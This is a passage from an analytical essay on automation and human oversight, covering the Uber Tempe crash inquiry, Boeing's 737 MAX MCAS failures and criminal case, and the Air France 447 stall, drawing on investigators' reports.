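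A single crash cannot show how much the automation contributed. The NTSB measured Vasquez's gaze on a trip that ended in a death, but Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. To know how typical she was, researchers would need the same measurements from trips that ended safely, including those on which an attentive operator braked for someone the software had misjudged. They would also need to compare operators working alone and in pairs to know whether a colleague beside her would have kept her eyes on the road. The crash does show that a trained operator with a good record, who was neither drunk nor tired, could spend a third of a trip looking away without anyone at the company knowing.

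### The dispute over the probable cause

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It said the contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

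Green agrees with almost all of the NTSB's analysis but finds this conclusion astonishing. The NTSB acknowledged that Uber had given Vasquez a job that people do badly, yet attributed the crash to her. Green suspects that it was following an old convention in accident investigation that treats the last event as the probable cause and earlier ones as contributing factors. If so, a fallback operator will be named the probable cause of almost any accident they fail to prevent, because their job is to step in last.

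Green would instead ask who had the most time and knowledge to prevent the death. Uber had months to design a safer test, while Vasquez had a few seconds. By the same standard, he assigns much of the responsibility to Herzberg, who could have waited for a gap in the traffic.

Green's argument is strong on Uber's part in the crash but weaker where he calls Vasquez's behaviour "an inevitable result of her circumstances". Anyone's attention would lapse at times over more than 70 laps of the same route, but that does not show that every operator would spend a third of a lap looking down. Green also criticises the car's lack of a timely alert to take over, which a Level 3 system should provide. But Uber was testing a system intended for Level 4, and had told its operators to watch constantly and step in without being prompted. Vasquez therefore had no good reason to wait for an alert, although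 one earlier in the trip may have led her to expect another.

Although the NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, it directed all six of its recommendations at organisations. It asked federal regulators to make developers submit safety assessments and to check that these included adequate monitoring of operators. It asked Arizona to require a plan for managing inattentive operators before allowing tests.

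### Who answered for the crash

Prosecutors charged only the operator. The county attorney's office responsible for Tempe had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Sheila Polk (2019), the Yavapai County Attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, but gave no reasons. She sent the case back for a decision on other charges. Because the video probably did not show events accurately, she recommended that an expert work out what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

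Prosecutors later charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) put her on supervised probation for three years. The plea left open whether the offence would count as a felony or a misdemeanour. At the hearing her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had sent her out without a second employee. According to NHPR, the prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road.

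The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a pattern in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure despite having had limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

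The criminal case fits this pattern. Uber had chosen to suppress the braking, disable Volvo's system and remove the second operator, but only Vasquez faced charges. During the investigation, an Uber manager phoned the lead detective to warn that Vasquez would take too much of the blame. According to Wired, the manager called the company "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility".

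The metaphor does not fit perfectly, because Vasquez had more control than it suggests. She could have overridden the car at any moment by touching the brake, though she could not control the design of a job that made watching so difficult. Uber also faced consequences. The NTSB criticised it at length, it paid settlements to Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended its tests in the state.

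### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It put a second person back in each car to log events and help watch the road. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, with a compulsory break after two.

A new camera system sounded a chime when the safety driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. The chime alone might have come too late for Herzberg, because Vasquez's last glance lasted only about five seconds. The reports would probably have helped more, since a supervisor who received one after each long glance could have discovered the habit weeks earlier.

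Other changes made the car less dependent on its operator. Uber's engineers worked with Volvo to keep the factory warning and braking systems active alongside Uber's own. They removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when it could only soften a collision. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, and it accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. When Uber ran the Tempe crash through a September 2018 version of this software, the simulated car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, started braking more than four seconds before that moment, and avoided her without the operator's help.

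## The 737 MAX crashes: crews not told what the automation could do

Unlike Vasquez, who had a clear job but was looking away from it, the pilots of the two Boeing 737 MAX airliners that crashed in 2018 and 2019 were fully occupied with the failure. The first crew did not know that the software causing it existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. The second crew's airline had received information about the software after the first crash, but the crew still lost control. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

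### What MCAS did

An airliner's tail has a small horizontal wing, the stabiliser, which tilts to raise or lower the nose. Pilots make quick corrections with the control column, which moves the elevator, a smaller hinged surface behind the stabiliser. To avoid having to keep pushing or pulling on the column, they "trim" the aircraft by adjusting the stabiliser with switches that run an electric motor.

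The 737 MAX had larger engines than the model before it. Boeing found in testing that they tended to push the nose up when the wings were already meeting the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* explains that MCAS was meant to counter this. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand and the flaps, panels that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing, were fully retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to lower the nose. Once the angle fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.

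MCAS read only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. If that sensor was stuck on a high value, lowering the nose did not change the reading, so MCAS never moved the stabiliser back. The pilots could stop or reverse the stabiliser's movement with their trim switches, but MCAS started again five seconds after they let go. If a pilot corrected only part of each movement, the nose ended up further down each time.

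The pilots already had several problems to deal with before MCAS activated. On all three flights where this happened, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker around takeoff. This device vibrates the control column to warn that the wings are about to stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also dropped below the first officer's. MCAS activated only after the crew had retracted the flaps. The nose then went down, the trim wheel in the cockpit turned by itself, and the column became heavy. Pilots usually respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, but these crews needed to raise it.

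### How pilots came not to know about it

The fullest account of MCAS's development is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it without the Republicans, after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records.

Boeing wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to move to the MAX without simulator training. According to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*, the House committee found that Boeing avoided presenting MCAS as a new function because doing so would have invited more scrutiny and perhaps a simulator requirement. Such a requirement could have cost Boeing up to $400 million under its contract with Southwest Airlines alone. The committee's chair, Peter DeFazio, said that Boeing employees agreed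 at a 2013 meeting never to talk about MCAS outside the company.

Boeing then removed references to MCAS from the pilots' material. The FAA had approved keeping the system out of the flight manuals, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. The captain of the Ethiopian flight switched to the MAX in July 2018 with a computer-based course.

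One argument for leaving out this kind of detail is that pilots already had a procedure for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves without being commanded to. They were to hold the column firmly, disconnect the autopilot and autothrottle, turn off the trim motor with two cutout switches, and trim by hand. This procedure works whatever is driving the motor, and a manual that described every possible cause would be very long.

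But the procedure helps only if pilots recognise the problem. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would recognise *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds and then stopped, or stopped when the pilot used the trim switches. Each time, it could look as though the pilot had fixed the problem. A pilot who knew that MCAS paused for only five seconds would have expected it to start again.

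The House committee also found that Boeing had rejected the idea of an MCAS indicator light. A light that came on whenever MCAS was moving the stabiliser would have shown the pilots where to look, but one that came on only when MCAS had failed might have stayed dark, because the software was working as designed on a wrong sensor reading. The alert that warns when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagree would have pointed to the source of the trouble, but Boeing had delivered 737 MAX aircraft on which it did not work.

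### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS acted when it should not, and relied on the pilots to deal with it. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the movement, could counter it without exceptional skill or strength, would immediately trim away any heavy force on the column, and would follow the procedures they had memorised. It concluded that they would react within four seconds. It therefore classed the failure as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and brings less demanding safety requirements.

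FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make assumptions like these, but the simulator tests Boeing used to support them were easier to handle than the real failure. Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would have, but did not simulate the false sensor reading. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop and the column grow heavy without a stick shaker or conflicting airspeeds to distract them.

In a November 2012 email, Boeing employees discussed a simulator session in which a company test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. The pilot judged the result "catastrophic". Another Boeing pilot, who had reacted faster in a session, wrote that the question needed more analysis. CBS News reports that six internal documents mentioned the result over several years, but Boeing never told the FAA or its customers, and no rule required it to.

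Boeing's assumption had to hold for ordinary airline crews, and even a test pilot did not meet it, though one slow response does not show how often pilots would be slow. On the Ethiopian flight, the first MCAS activation moved the stabiliser by 2.5 units in nine seconds. Stopping it after four seconds would have prevented more than half of that movement, but a pilot who took ten seconds would have prevented none of it.

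The 2012 session also came before Boeing changed MCAS so that it could move the stabiliser further and act at lower speeds. Sources differ on how thoroughly Boeing checked the new version. Aviation Week, describing the House committee's findings, reports that Boeing did not repeat its safety assessments. The NTSB writes that after the 2016 change Boeing had pilots re-evaluate the hazards in a simulator and kept the same classification. In either case, Boeing did not test the combination of alerts that a false reading would produce. In 2016 an engineer watched a pilot struggle in a simulator and asked about repeated MCAS activations. The committee found that Boeing did not investigate the question thoroughly.

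### Two crews in the same aircraft

Three crews are known to have faced this failure in flight.

| | Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 10 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the cockpit | Two pilots and an off-duty third | Two pilots | Two pilots |
| Gap between the two sensors | About 20° | About 20° | About 59° |
| Told about MCAS | No | No | Airline had sent out information |
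| Cutout switches | Used for the rest of the flight | Not used | Used, then switched back |
| Outcome | Landed in Jakarta | Crashed after 13 minutes | Crashed after 6 minutes |

The two Lion Air crews flew the same aircraft a day apart. A mechanic in Denpasar had just fitted a refurbished sensor to its left side, and on the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised what was happening and told the other two what to do. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and turned it off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the 90-minute flight.

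This crew had never heard of MCAS, so it was possible to survive the failure without knowing its cause. But they had help that Boeing had not assumed in its assessment. The third pilot was free to watch the trim because he had no controls to hold or radio calls to make. One flight is not enough to tell whether that freedom mattered more than his skill, but neither Flight 610 nor Flight 302 had anyone in that position.

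In the maintenance log, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a caution light, but did not mention the stick shaker, the moving stabiliser or the cutout switches. According to the House committee, these omissions deprived the next crew, the pilots of Flight 610, of information that could have helped them identify the problem.

After takeoff the next day, the pilots of Flight 610 retracted the flaps and MCAS lowered the nose. They trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which stopped MCAS because it could not act with the flaps out. A crew who knew how the system worked could have left the flaps extended and turned back to the airport. But the pilots retracted them, and over the next six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. They countered it each time with the trim switches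 until the last few, when they did not trim back far enough, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing had assumed that the pilots would counter the movement, and they did so repeatedly, but they never reached the step that would have stopped it.

### What the Ethiopian crew had been told

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that changed the 737 MAX flight manual. The directive warned that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim and increasing force on the column. It told pilots to carry out the existing runaway stabiliser procedure and leave the cutout switches off for the rest of the flight. It did not mention MCAS by name, as Aviation Week points out.

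A pilot who had read only the directive would therefore have known the symptoms and the remedy, but not that a particular piece of software was responsible or when it could act. Airlines received more than the directive. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that in the weeks after the crash, Boeing and the FAA decided that airlines needed information about the system itself, including how to counteract it. Regulators in many countries, including Ethiopia, ordered airlines to pass on Boeing's instructions but did not order any formal training.

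Ethiopian Airlines sent the material to its pilots through Logipad, an application that stores flight documents. France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, took part in the inquiry and says the material included information about MCAS. It criticises the airline for using Logipad alone, because the airline could not tell whether its pilots had read or understood the information.

Ethiopia's investigators, the EAIB, concluded that the two pilots knew about the directive. The pilots' conversation supports this, because the first officer suggested the cutout switches by name, but it does not show how much they knew about MCAS. Neither pilot mentions MCAS in the transcript included in the EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), although the NTSB objects that this transcript leaves out important statements.

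They had probably not practised for it. The House committee repeats a newspaper report that the captain had not trained in the airline's 737 MAX simulator, but the EAIB lists two checks for him in a MAX simulator. Both took place by 1 October 2018, four weeks before the first crash, when pilots had not yet heard of MCAS. The first officer qualified on the 737 in December 2018 and had 361 flying hours in total. The captain, who was 29, had 8,122 hours, 103 of them on the MAX.

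An FAA office began reviewing MCAS in January 2019. A draft of its findings implied that Boeing's assumptions about how quickly pilots would react were wrong, but the draft was still under review when Flight 302 crashed in March.

### Why the cutout switches did not save Flight 302

The left sensor failed just after takeoff, while the captain was flying. The BEA cites tests and analysis by the sensor's manufacturer, which concluded that something, most likely a bird, had hit it. The reading jumped to 74.5°, as if air were striking the aircraft almost from below. The stick shaker started, and the captain tried three times to engage the autopilot.

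The third attempt to engage the autopilot worked, but the autopilot was receiving the same false data. It had calculated a minimum safe speed far above the real one, and it lowered the nose to reach that speed. It disconnected after 32 seconds. By then the crew had started retracting the flaps, and MCAS could activate once the autopilot was off and the flaps were up.

| Time | What happened | Stabiliser (4 is neutral, lower is nose-down) |
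|---|---|---|
| 5:40:00 | MCAS acts for nine seconds | Falls from 4.6 to 2.1 |
| 5:40:14 | Captain trims nose-up for two seconds | Rises to 2.3 |
| 5:40:22 | MCAS acts again | Falls |
| 5:40:28 | Captain trims nose-up for nine seconds | Returns to 2.3 |
| 5:40:38 | Crew turn off the trim motor | Stays at 2.3 |
| 5:40:43 | MCAS commands a third movement | Does not move |
| 5:41:49 | First officer tries to turn the trim wheel by hand | Does not move |
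| 5:43:11 | Motor back on, two brief nose-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 5:43:21 | MCAS acts for the last time | Falls to 1.0 |
| 5:43:44 | Recording ends | |

Turning off the stabiliser motor blocked MCAS's third command, as intended. But the captain had cancelled only the second of the two earlier movements, so the stabiliser was still in a nose-down position. Turning off the motor also disabled the electric trim switches, which were the easiest way to bring the stabiliser back. The written instructions were safer because they told pilots to trim the nose up electrically first, then turn off the motor if they needed to.

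The crew now had to turn the trim wheel by hand. The engines had been at takeoff power since the start of the flight, and the aircraft was flying at 332 knots when the crew turned off the trim motor. It soon passed its 340-knot limit and settled between 360 and 375 knots. At those speeds the air pressed so hard on the stabiliser that the first officer could not turn the wheel. He tried for a few seconds, then told the captain it was not working.

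The autothrottle should have reduced engine power, but the false reading had affected it too. One broken sensor had therefore both triggered MCAS and helped to disable the crew's defence against it, the manual wheel. The wheel needed neither electricity nor software, but it worked only if the aircraft was slow enough. The pilots could still have pulled back the throttles themselves. They noticed the overspeed warning and said "speed" to each other several times, but neither reduced the power.

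For more than two minutes they held the nose up by pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kg). The captain kept asking the first officer to pull with him. At 5:42:54 they checked a caution light and both read out "left alpha vane", the name of the broken sensor, but nothing in the published transcript suggests that they linked the sensor to the stabiliser. The motor was back on seventeen seconds later.

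The directive had told the crew not to turn the trim motor back on, but they had few options left. The trim wheel was stuck, and the captain had just said that pulling on the column was not enough. With the motor running again, they had ten seconds before MCAS acted. They tried to engage the autopilot and trimmed the nose up only briefly. They might have recovered if they had held down the trim switches until the column felt light, then turned the motor off again. To plan that, they needed to know that MCAS would wait five seconds after they released the switches. MCAS lowered the nose once more, and the aircraft hit the ground at around 500 knots, killing all 157 people on board.

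### Whether better crews would have coped

Investigators disagreed sharply about the Ethiopian pilots. The EAIB named MCAS as the only probable cause, and all ten of its contributing factors concerned the system's design or Boeing's assumptions. The BEA and the NTSB accepted its account of MCAS but thought the EAIB had ignored the crew's role. In comments quoted by Aviation Week, the NTSB wrote that following the existing procedures "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane".

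The BEA's strongest evidence comes from the first 75 seconds of the emergency, before MCAS acted. The pilots should have responded to the stick shaker from memory by disconnecting the autopilot and autothrottle. They left the autothrottle on, and the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot. The BEA also points to poor communication between them. When the captain asked "What's going on?", the first officer did not answer. These failures mattered later, because the pilots could have turned the trim wheel if the aircraft had been flying at a normal speed.

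The EAIB replied that the pilots had acted as Boeing's recommended training had taught them. Crews usually practised stalls with the autothrottle already off, and the training did not cover a stall warning during departure. The EAIB argued that the stick shaker and the contradictory signals could cause "a total loss of understanding". This plausibly explains what the pilots did, but it also suggests that their training was inadequate, which the BEA and NTSB wanted the EAIB to examine.

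The agencies disagreed about whether messages warning of conflicting airspeeds and altitudes appeared on the pilots' screens. The EAIB believed they did not. The flight recorder does not store these messages, but the BEA and the NTSB concluded from simulator tests that they did appear. The BEA thinks the pilots probably never noticed them. If so, they were like the alerts in Boeing's safety case, which could help only if someone under great stress looked at the right part of the screen.

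All of these bodies had reasons to favour a particular account of the crash. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and the EAIB answers to its transport ministry. The NTSB represented the country that had designed and certified the aircraft. The BEA is harder to dismiss as biased, and it agreed with the NTSB about the crew. The NTSB had also criticised Boeing in 2019 for not considering how multiple alerts would affect pilots, so its view of the crew was not an attempt to excuse the design.

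The Indonesian report on Flight 610 found that Boeing, the airline and the pilots had all contributed to the crash. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the report noted that the captain had shown poor technique in a stall exercise in 2015. It also recommended that Boeing redesign MCAS to suit "a larger population of flight-rated pilots". The captain and first officer each had more than 4,000 hours on 737s, so inexperience does not explain the crash.

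Better crews could probably have saved both flights. A different crew landed the Lion Air aircraft safely on 28 October, the day before it crashed, despite the same fault, and the Ethiopian pilots had several chances to reduce speed or trim further. The BEA reported that pilots in later simulator sessions found it instinctive to keep trimming until the column felt light. But those pilots were taking part in an investigation and presumably knew what to expect.

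Boeing had classed the failure as "major" because it expected whichever crew was flying to respond promptly and correctly, but the first three crews known to have faced it did not. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses differed on all three flights and that none matched Boeing's assumptions, even on the flight that landed safely. Three flights are a small sample, and other crews may have dealt with the problem without anyone hearing about it, just as the captain of the 28 October flight left the most important part out of his log.

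### Boeing's response and the criminal case

Boeing has acknowledged that its assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond were wrong. When the House committee published its findings, the company said it had learned "many hard lessons" from the crashes and from its own mistakes. Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate, since two aircraft of a model that met them had crashed within five months.

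Regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019 and required changes to its flight control computers and to pilot training before airlines could fly it again. Boeing had begun work on the software after the first crash, and the NTSB describes the revised MCAS as having additional layers of protection. A group of 737 pilots met near London in September 2020 to evaluate the proposed training. The software changes mattered more because they made MCAS less likely to act on a false reading, whereas training still relies on a crew to respond well.

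The criminal case concerned what Boeing had told the FAA about MCAS. In January 2021 the Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed not to pursue the charge if Boeing met conditions set out in an agreement. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, Boeing admitted the conspiracy in that agreement. In May 2024 the department decided Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal in December 2024.

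The department changed course in 2025 and signed a new agreement not to prosecute Boeing, which would pay $1.1 billion and make reforms. It asked the judge to dismiss the charge, arguing that a trial might end with a verdict that spared Boeing any further punishment, Fortune (2025) reported. O'Connor granted the request on 6 November 2025, though he wrote that the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability", according to FlightGlobal. He said he had no power to refuse merely because he disagreed with the prosecutors.

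Some of the victims' families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against them in March 2026 and refused in May to rehear the case. The ruling took effect on 18 June, so the case remained dismissed and Boeing was not convicted.

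## Air France 447: a sudden handover at high altitude

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 lost their automation, whereas those of the two 737 MAX aircraft had to fight software that kept acting. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, the Airbus A330 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on autopilot when ice disrupted its airspeed readings. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand at 35,000 feet, in cloud and darkness. The engines and flight controls still worked, but 4 minutes and 23 seconds later the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

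Search teams took almost two years to find the wreckage, at a depth of 3,900 metres. The BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) draws on about 1,300 kinds of measurement from the flight data recorder and two hours of cockpit sound. These recordings show what the pilots did almost second by second, but what the pilots believed is partly guesswork. The flight data recorder did not store the airspeed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the pilot who was flying, so the investigators could only partly reconstruct it.

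### Stalls and alternate law

A wing's lift depends on its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air. Increasing the angle adds lift up to a point, beyond which lift falls and the wing stalls. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, and the aircraft usually loses height. The angle of attack can differ from the nose's angle above the horizon. Late in the flight, Flight 447's nose was about 15 degrees up, but the aircraft was falling so fast that the air met its wings at more than 40 degrees.

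At high altitude and the A330's cruising speed, raising the angle of attack by only about 1.5 degrees is enough to set off the stall warning. The pilots have no instrument that shows this angle, so they must judge it from other readings, mainly airspeed.

The A330's flight computers normally prevent it from stalling. The pilot's sidestick sends electrical signals to these computers, which determine how far the control surfaces move. Under their usual rules, called "normal law", the aircraft will not stall even if a pilot holds the stick fully back. When the computers reject their airspeed data, they switch to "alternate law", which lacks this protection. The stall warning still works, and plays a recorded voice repeating "stall", followed by a noise like a cricket.

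Three systems measure airspeed, each using a pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that senses the pressure of the oncoming air. The computers reject any reading that differs too much from the other two. This protects the aircraft from one faulty probe, but all three probes were flying through the same ice crystals, which built up in the tubes faster than the heaters could clear them. Such blockages generally last only a minute or two.

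### From disconnection to impact

The captain had left for his rest break eight minutes earlier. The copilot in the right-hand seat, aged 32, was flying. The other copilot, aged 37, was monitoring and had more than five times as many hours on the A330. The captain had implied that the younger man was in charge but never said so. *Sustained Stall* (Lacagnina, 2012), an account of the investigation for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that the BEA questioned this choice because of the difference in experience.

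| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic thrust control. The aircraft rolls right, and the pilot flying takes over and pulls the nose up |
| 2:10:16 | The monitoring pilot says they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law |
| 2:10:27 | He tells his colleague twice to go back down |
| 2:10:36 | The left-hand airspeed display recovers and shows 223 knots |
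| 2:10:51 | The sustained stall warning begins. The pilot flying selects full thrust and pulls the nose up |
| About 2:11:06 | All three airspeed displays agree again, at 185 knots |
| 2:11:42 | The captain returns. Within seconds the airspeeds become invalid and the stall warning stops |
| About 2:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning soon returns |
| 2:14:17 | The ground proximity warning sounds |
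| 2:14:28 | The recording ends at impact |

The pilot flying had to correct the roll. He moved the stick almost fully from side to side while also pulling it back. The nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft climbed and lost speed. When the BEA simulated about the first 50 seconds without his inputs, the aircraft gradually banked, but its pitch and altitude changed little. The climb therefore came mainly from his inputs and only slightly from turbulence.

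He did lower the nose when his colleague told him to descend. By 2:10:49 it was about 6 degrees above the horizon and the angle of attack was just under 5 degrees, but the aircraft was still climbing. The stall warning began two seconds later. Lowering the nose further at that point would have brought the aircraft back within its limits.

The pilot flying kept pulling back on his sidestick, and the aircraft automatically trimmed its stabiliser to match, from 3 degrees nose-up to 13 in about a minute. The aircraft climbed to around 38,000 feet, then fell. At 2:11:37 the monitoring pilot took control, but the pilot flying took it back almost at once without saying so. When the captain returned to the cockpit, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. According to Lacagnina, the crew never mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that came with it.

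The emergency began when the airspeed readings failed, but they returned about a minute later. All three airspeed displays then worked while the pilots held the aircraft in a stall, until the stall became so deep that the readings failed again.

### What the pilots saw and heard

When the autopilot disconnected, the pilots knew they had to fly by hand, but they had to work out why it had disconnected. A central screen listed consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot and of the protections against stalling. None of the messages identified the airspeed failure or gave an "explicit indication that could allow a rapid and accurate diagnosis", in the BEA's words, quoted by Lacagnina. The monitoring pilot spent several seconds reading out the messages in no clear order. He had already noticed that the speeds were wrong, but neither pilot called for the procedure for that problem.

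The audible warnings were not much help either. The stall warning sounded twice within ten seconds of the disconnection, each time for less than a second, and the monitoring pilot asked, "What was that?" According to the BEA, these warnings should have lasted longer. The warning's threshold depends on the aircraft's speed, so the iced probes probably raised it and cut the warning short. An alert for leaving the assigned altitude sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the disconnection and the sustained stall warning. It was correct, but it may have made the more urgent warning harder to pick out. The BEA also cited research suggesting that people under a heavy workload can fail to take in an alarm, especially when it conflicts with what they see.

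The flight director may have been the most harmful display. Its two crossed bars on each pilot's main screen show which way to steer, and pilots follow them for most of a normal flight. The bars disappear when the computers have too few credible airspeeds, and come back automatically when two airspeeds agree. On Flight 447 they disappeared and returned several times. For ten seconds from 2:10:26 they were set for a climb of 6,000 feet per minute, just as the monitoring pilot was telling his colleague to descend. From 2:10:47 they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet per minute, and they stayed on through most of the sustained stall warning.

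Nobody can tell from the recorder whether the pilot flying followed the flight director bars, but following them could explain why he lowered the nose too little and then kept raising it. The crew should have switched the flight director off as part of the unreliable airspeed procedure, but the bars were most likely to mislead a crew that had not yet worked out which procedure to use.

When the measured airspeed falls below 60 knots on all three systems, the computers treat the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and silence the stall warning. Engineers designed it this way to prevent false alarms, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. Flight 447 was falling so steeply that its measured speeds dropped below this limit, and the warning stopped after 54 seconds, even though the stall was getting worse. When the pilot flying later lowered the nose, the readings became valid again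 and the warning returned. A pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

This trap cannot explain how the stall began, because the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds before it stopped. It may help explain why the crew did not recover, and why the captain, who walked in as the warning stopped, also failed to recognise the stall.

The pilots may have thought they were flying too fast. The pilot flying cut the engines to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes, which makes sense only if an aircraft is going too fast. Learmount (2012), the safety editor of Flightglobal, treats this belief as established by the cockpit recording, while Lacagnina reports only that the BEA thought it possible. The instruments gave some support to the idea. An arrow predicting the aircraft's speed probably pointed upwards around the time of the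 stall warning, as the right-hand probe cleared and its reading jumped.

### What training had left out

All three pilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in an A330 simulator within the 15 months before the crash, and the pilot flying had done so four months before it. But the exercise took place shortly after takeoff. The aircraft stayed in normal law, no alarm sounded, and the pilots had to notice that the indicated speed did not fit the pitch and thrust. Some pilots who had done the exercise told the BEA that it surprised them little or not at all, because they were expecting to use the procedure.

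Air France chose a low-altitude exercise because it could not cover every phase of flight and thought failures near the ground were the most dangerous. This was reasonable for a single exercise, but neither copilot had practised the procedure at cruising altitude or trained in flying by hand there.

The crew had little training in stalls. Pilots learn to recover from stalls in light aircraft early in their careers. At Air France, they practiced again when qualifying on the smaller A320, in a planned demonstration at low altitude. Their training for the A330 and their regular simulator sessions did not cover stalls. The procedure was to reduce the angle of attack and apply full thrust at the first sign of a stall, and pilots expected to lose very little height. At high altitude, the engines have less power to spare and the aircraft has to descend to recover. Lacagnina notes that applying full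 thrust and raising the nose, as the pilot flying did, was typical of how pilots learned to respond near the ground.

Simulators could not have filled this gap completely. They reproduce an aircraft's behaviour from flight test data, and no such data existed for an A330 in a full stall. They could show pilots the approach to a stall but not the violent shaking that follows.

Airbus's training manual stated that pilots did not need training to recover from unusual attitudes because the aircraft's protections made it unnecessary. Flight 447 lost those protections just when its pilots needed that training. Bainbridge had worried that skills would fade through disuse, but here the manufacturer had used the automation as a reason not to teach the skill.

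Experience on the job did little to help. In the 30 days before the flight, the pilot flying had logged 61 hours, with two takeoffs and one landing. More years on such routes would not necessarily have given him much more practice. In 2006 an internal Air France review had found that long-haul pilots' flying skills were sometimes weak and that many had lost general aeronautical knowledge. The airline restructured its courses in response, but the gaps in stall training remained three years later.

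### How earlier crews coped

Other Airbus A330s and A340s had lost their airspeed readings in cruise before Flight 447. The BEA examined 13 such events at five airlines. The autopilot disconnected in all 13. The stall warning sounded in nine, and in 12 the aircraft remained in alternate law for the rest of the flight. The longest continuous loss of readings lasted 3 minutes and 20 seconds, much longer than on Flight 447.

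None of these crews seems to have carried out the unreliable airspeed procedure. They did not switch off the flight directors, promptly set the recommended thrust, or try to hold the recommended pitch of 5 degrees. Four did not correctly identify the problem. The crews survived because they kept the nose near its normal cruising position or descended. Most stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude, while five descended deliberately after a stall warning, one of them by 3,500 feet. Eventually the probes cleared and the crews switched the autopilot back on.

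The BEA also compared accounts from crews in 17 events, two of which were among the 13. The crews found the situation hard to analyse, and some did not know which of the many warnings to deal with first. Some saw no need for a procedure titled "unreliable airspeed" because they were sure the speeds were wrong. The crews noticed the stall warning but were surprised by it, and many thought it was inconsistent with what the aircraft was doing.

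In most of the 13 events, the warning was valid because turbulence had briefly pushed the angle of attack over the threshold, which is low at cruising speed in alternate law. The aircraft then settled, so a crew who ignored the warning usually came to no harm. Pilots who heard about such events could easily have learned to distrust the one signal that would have shown the crew of Flight 447 what was wrong.

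The most similar case was a flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003, which the BEA left out of the 13 because it had no report from the crew. At least two probes iced up, and both pilots pulled back on their sticks, one of them all the way. The nose rose to 13 degrees. The stall warning sounded several times, but each time the crew pushed the nose down hard. This went on for four minutes, during which the altitude varied by less than 600 feet.

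Pilots can also misread a stall without this kind of automation, as they did in a 1974 accident. Ice blocked the airspeed probes of a Northwest Airlines Boeing 727 whose crew had not switched on the probe heating, and the false readings rose as the aircraft climbed. When the stall warning shook the controls, the pilots mistook the shaking for buffeting caused by excessive speed, raised the nose further and stalled the aircraft. The NTSB told the US regulator to remind pilots that they could fly by pitch when their airspeed readings were unreliable.

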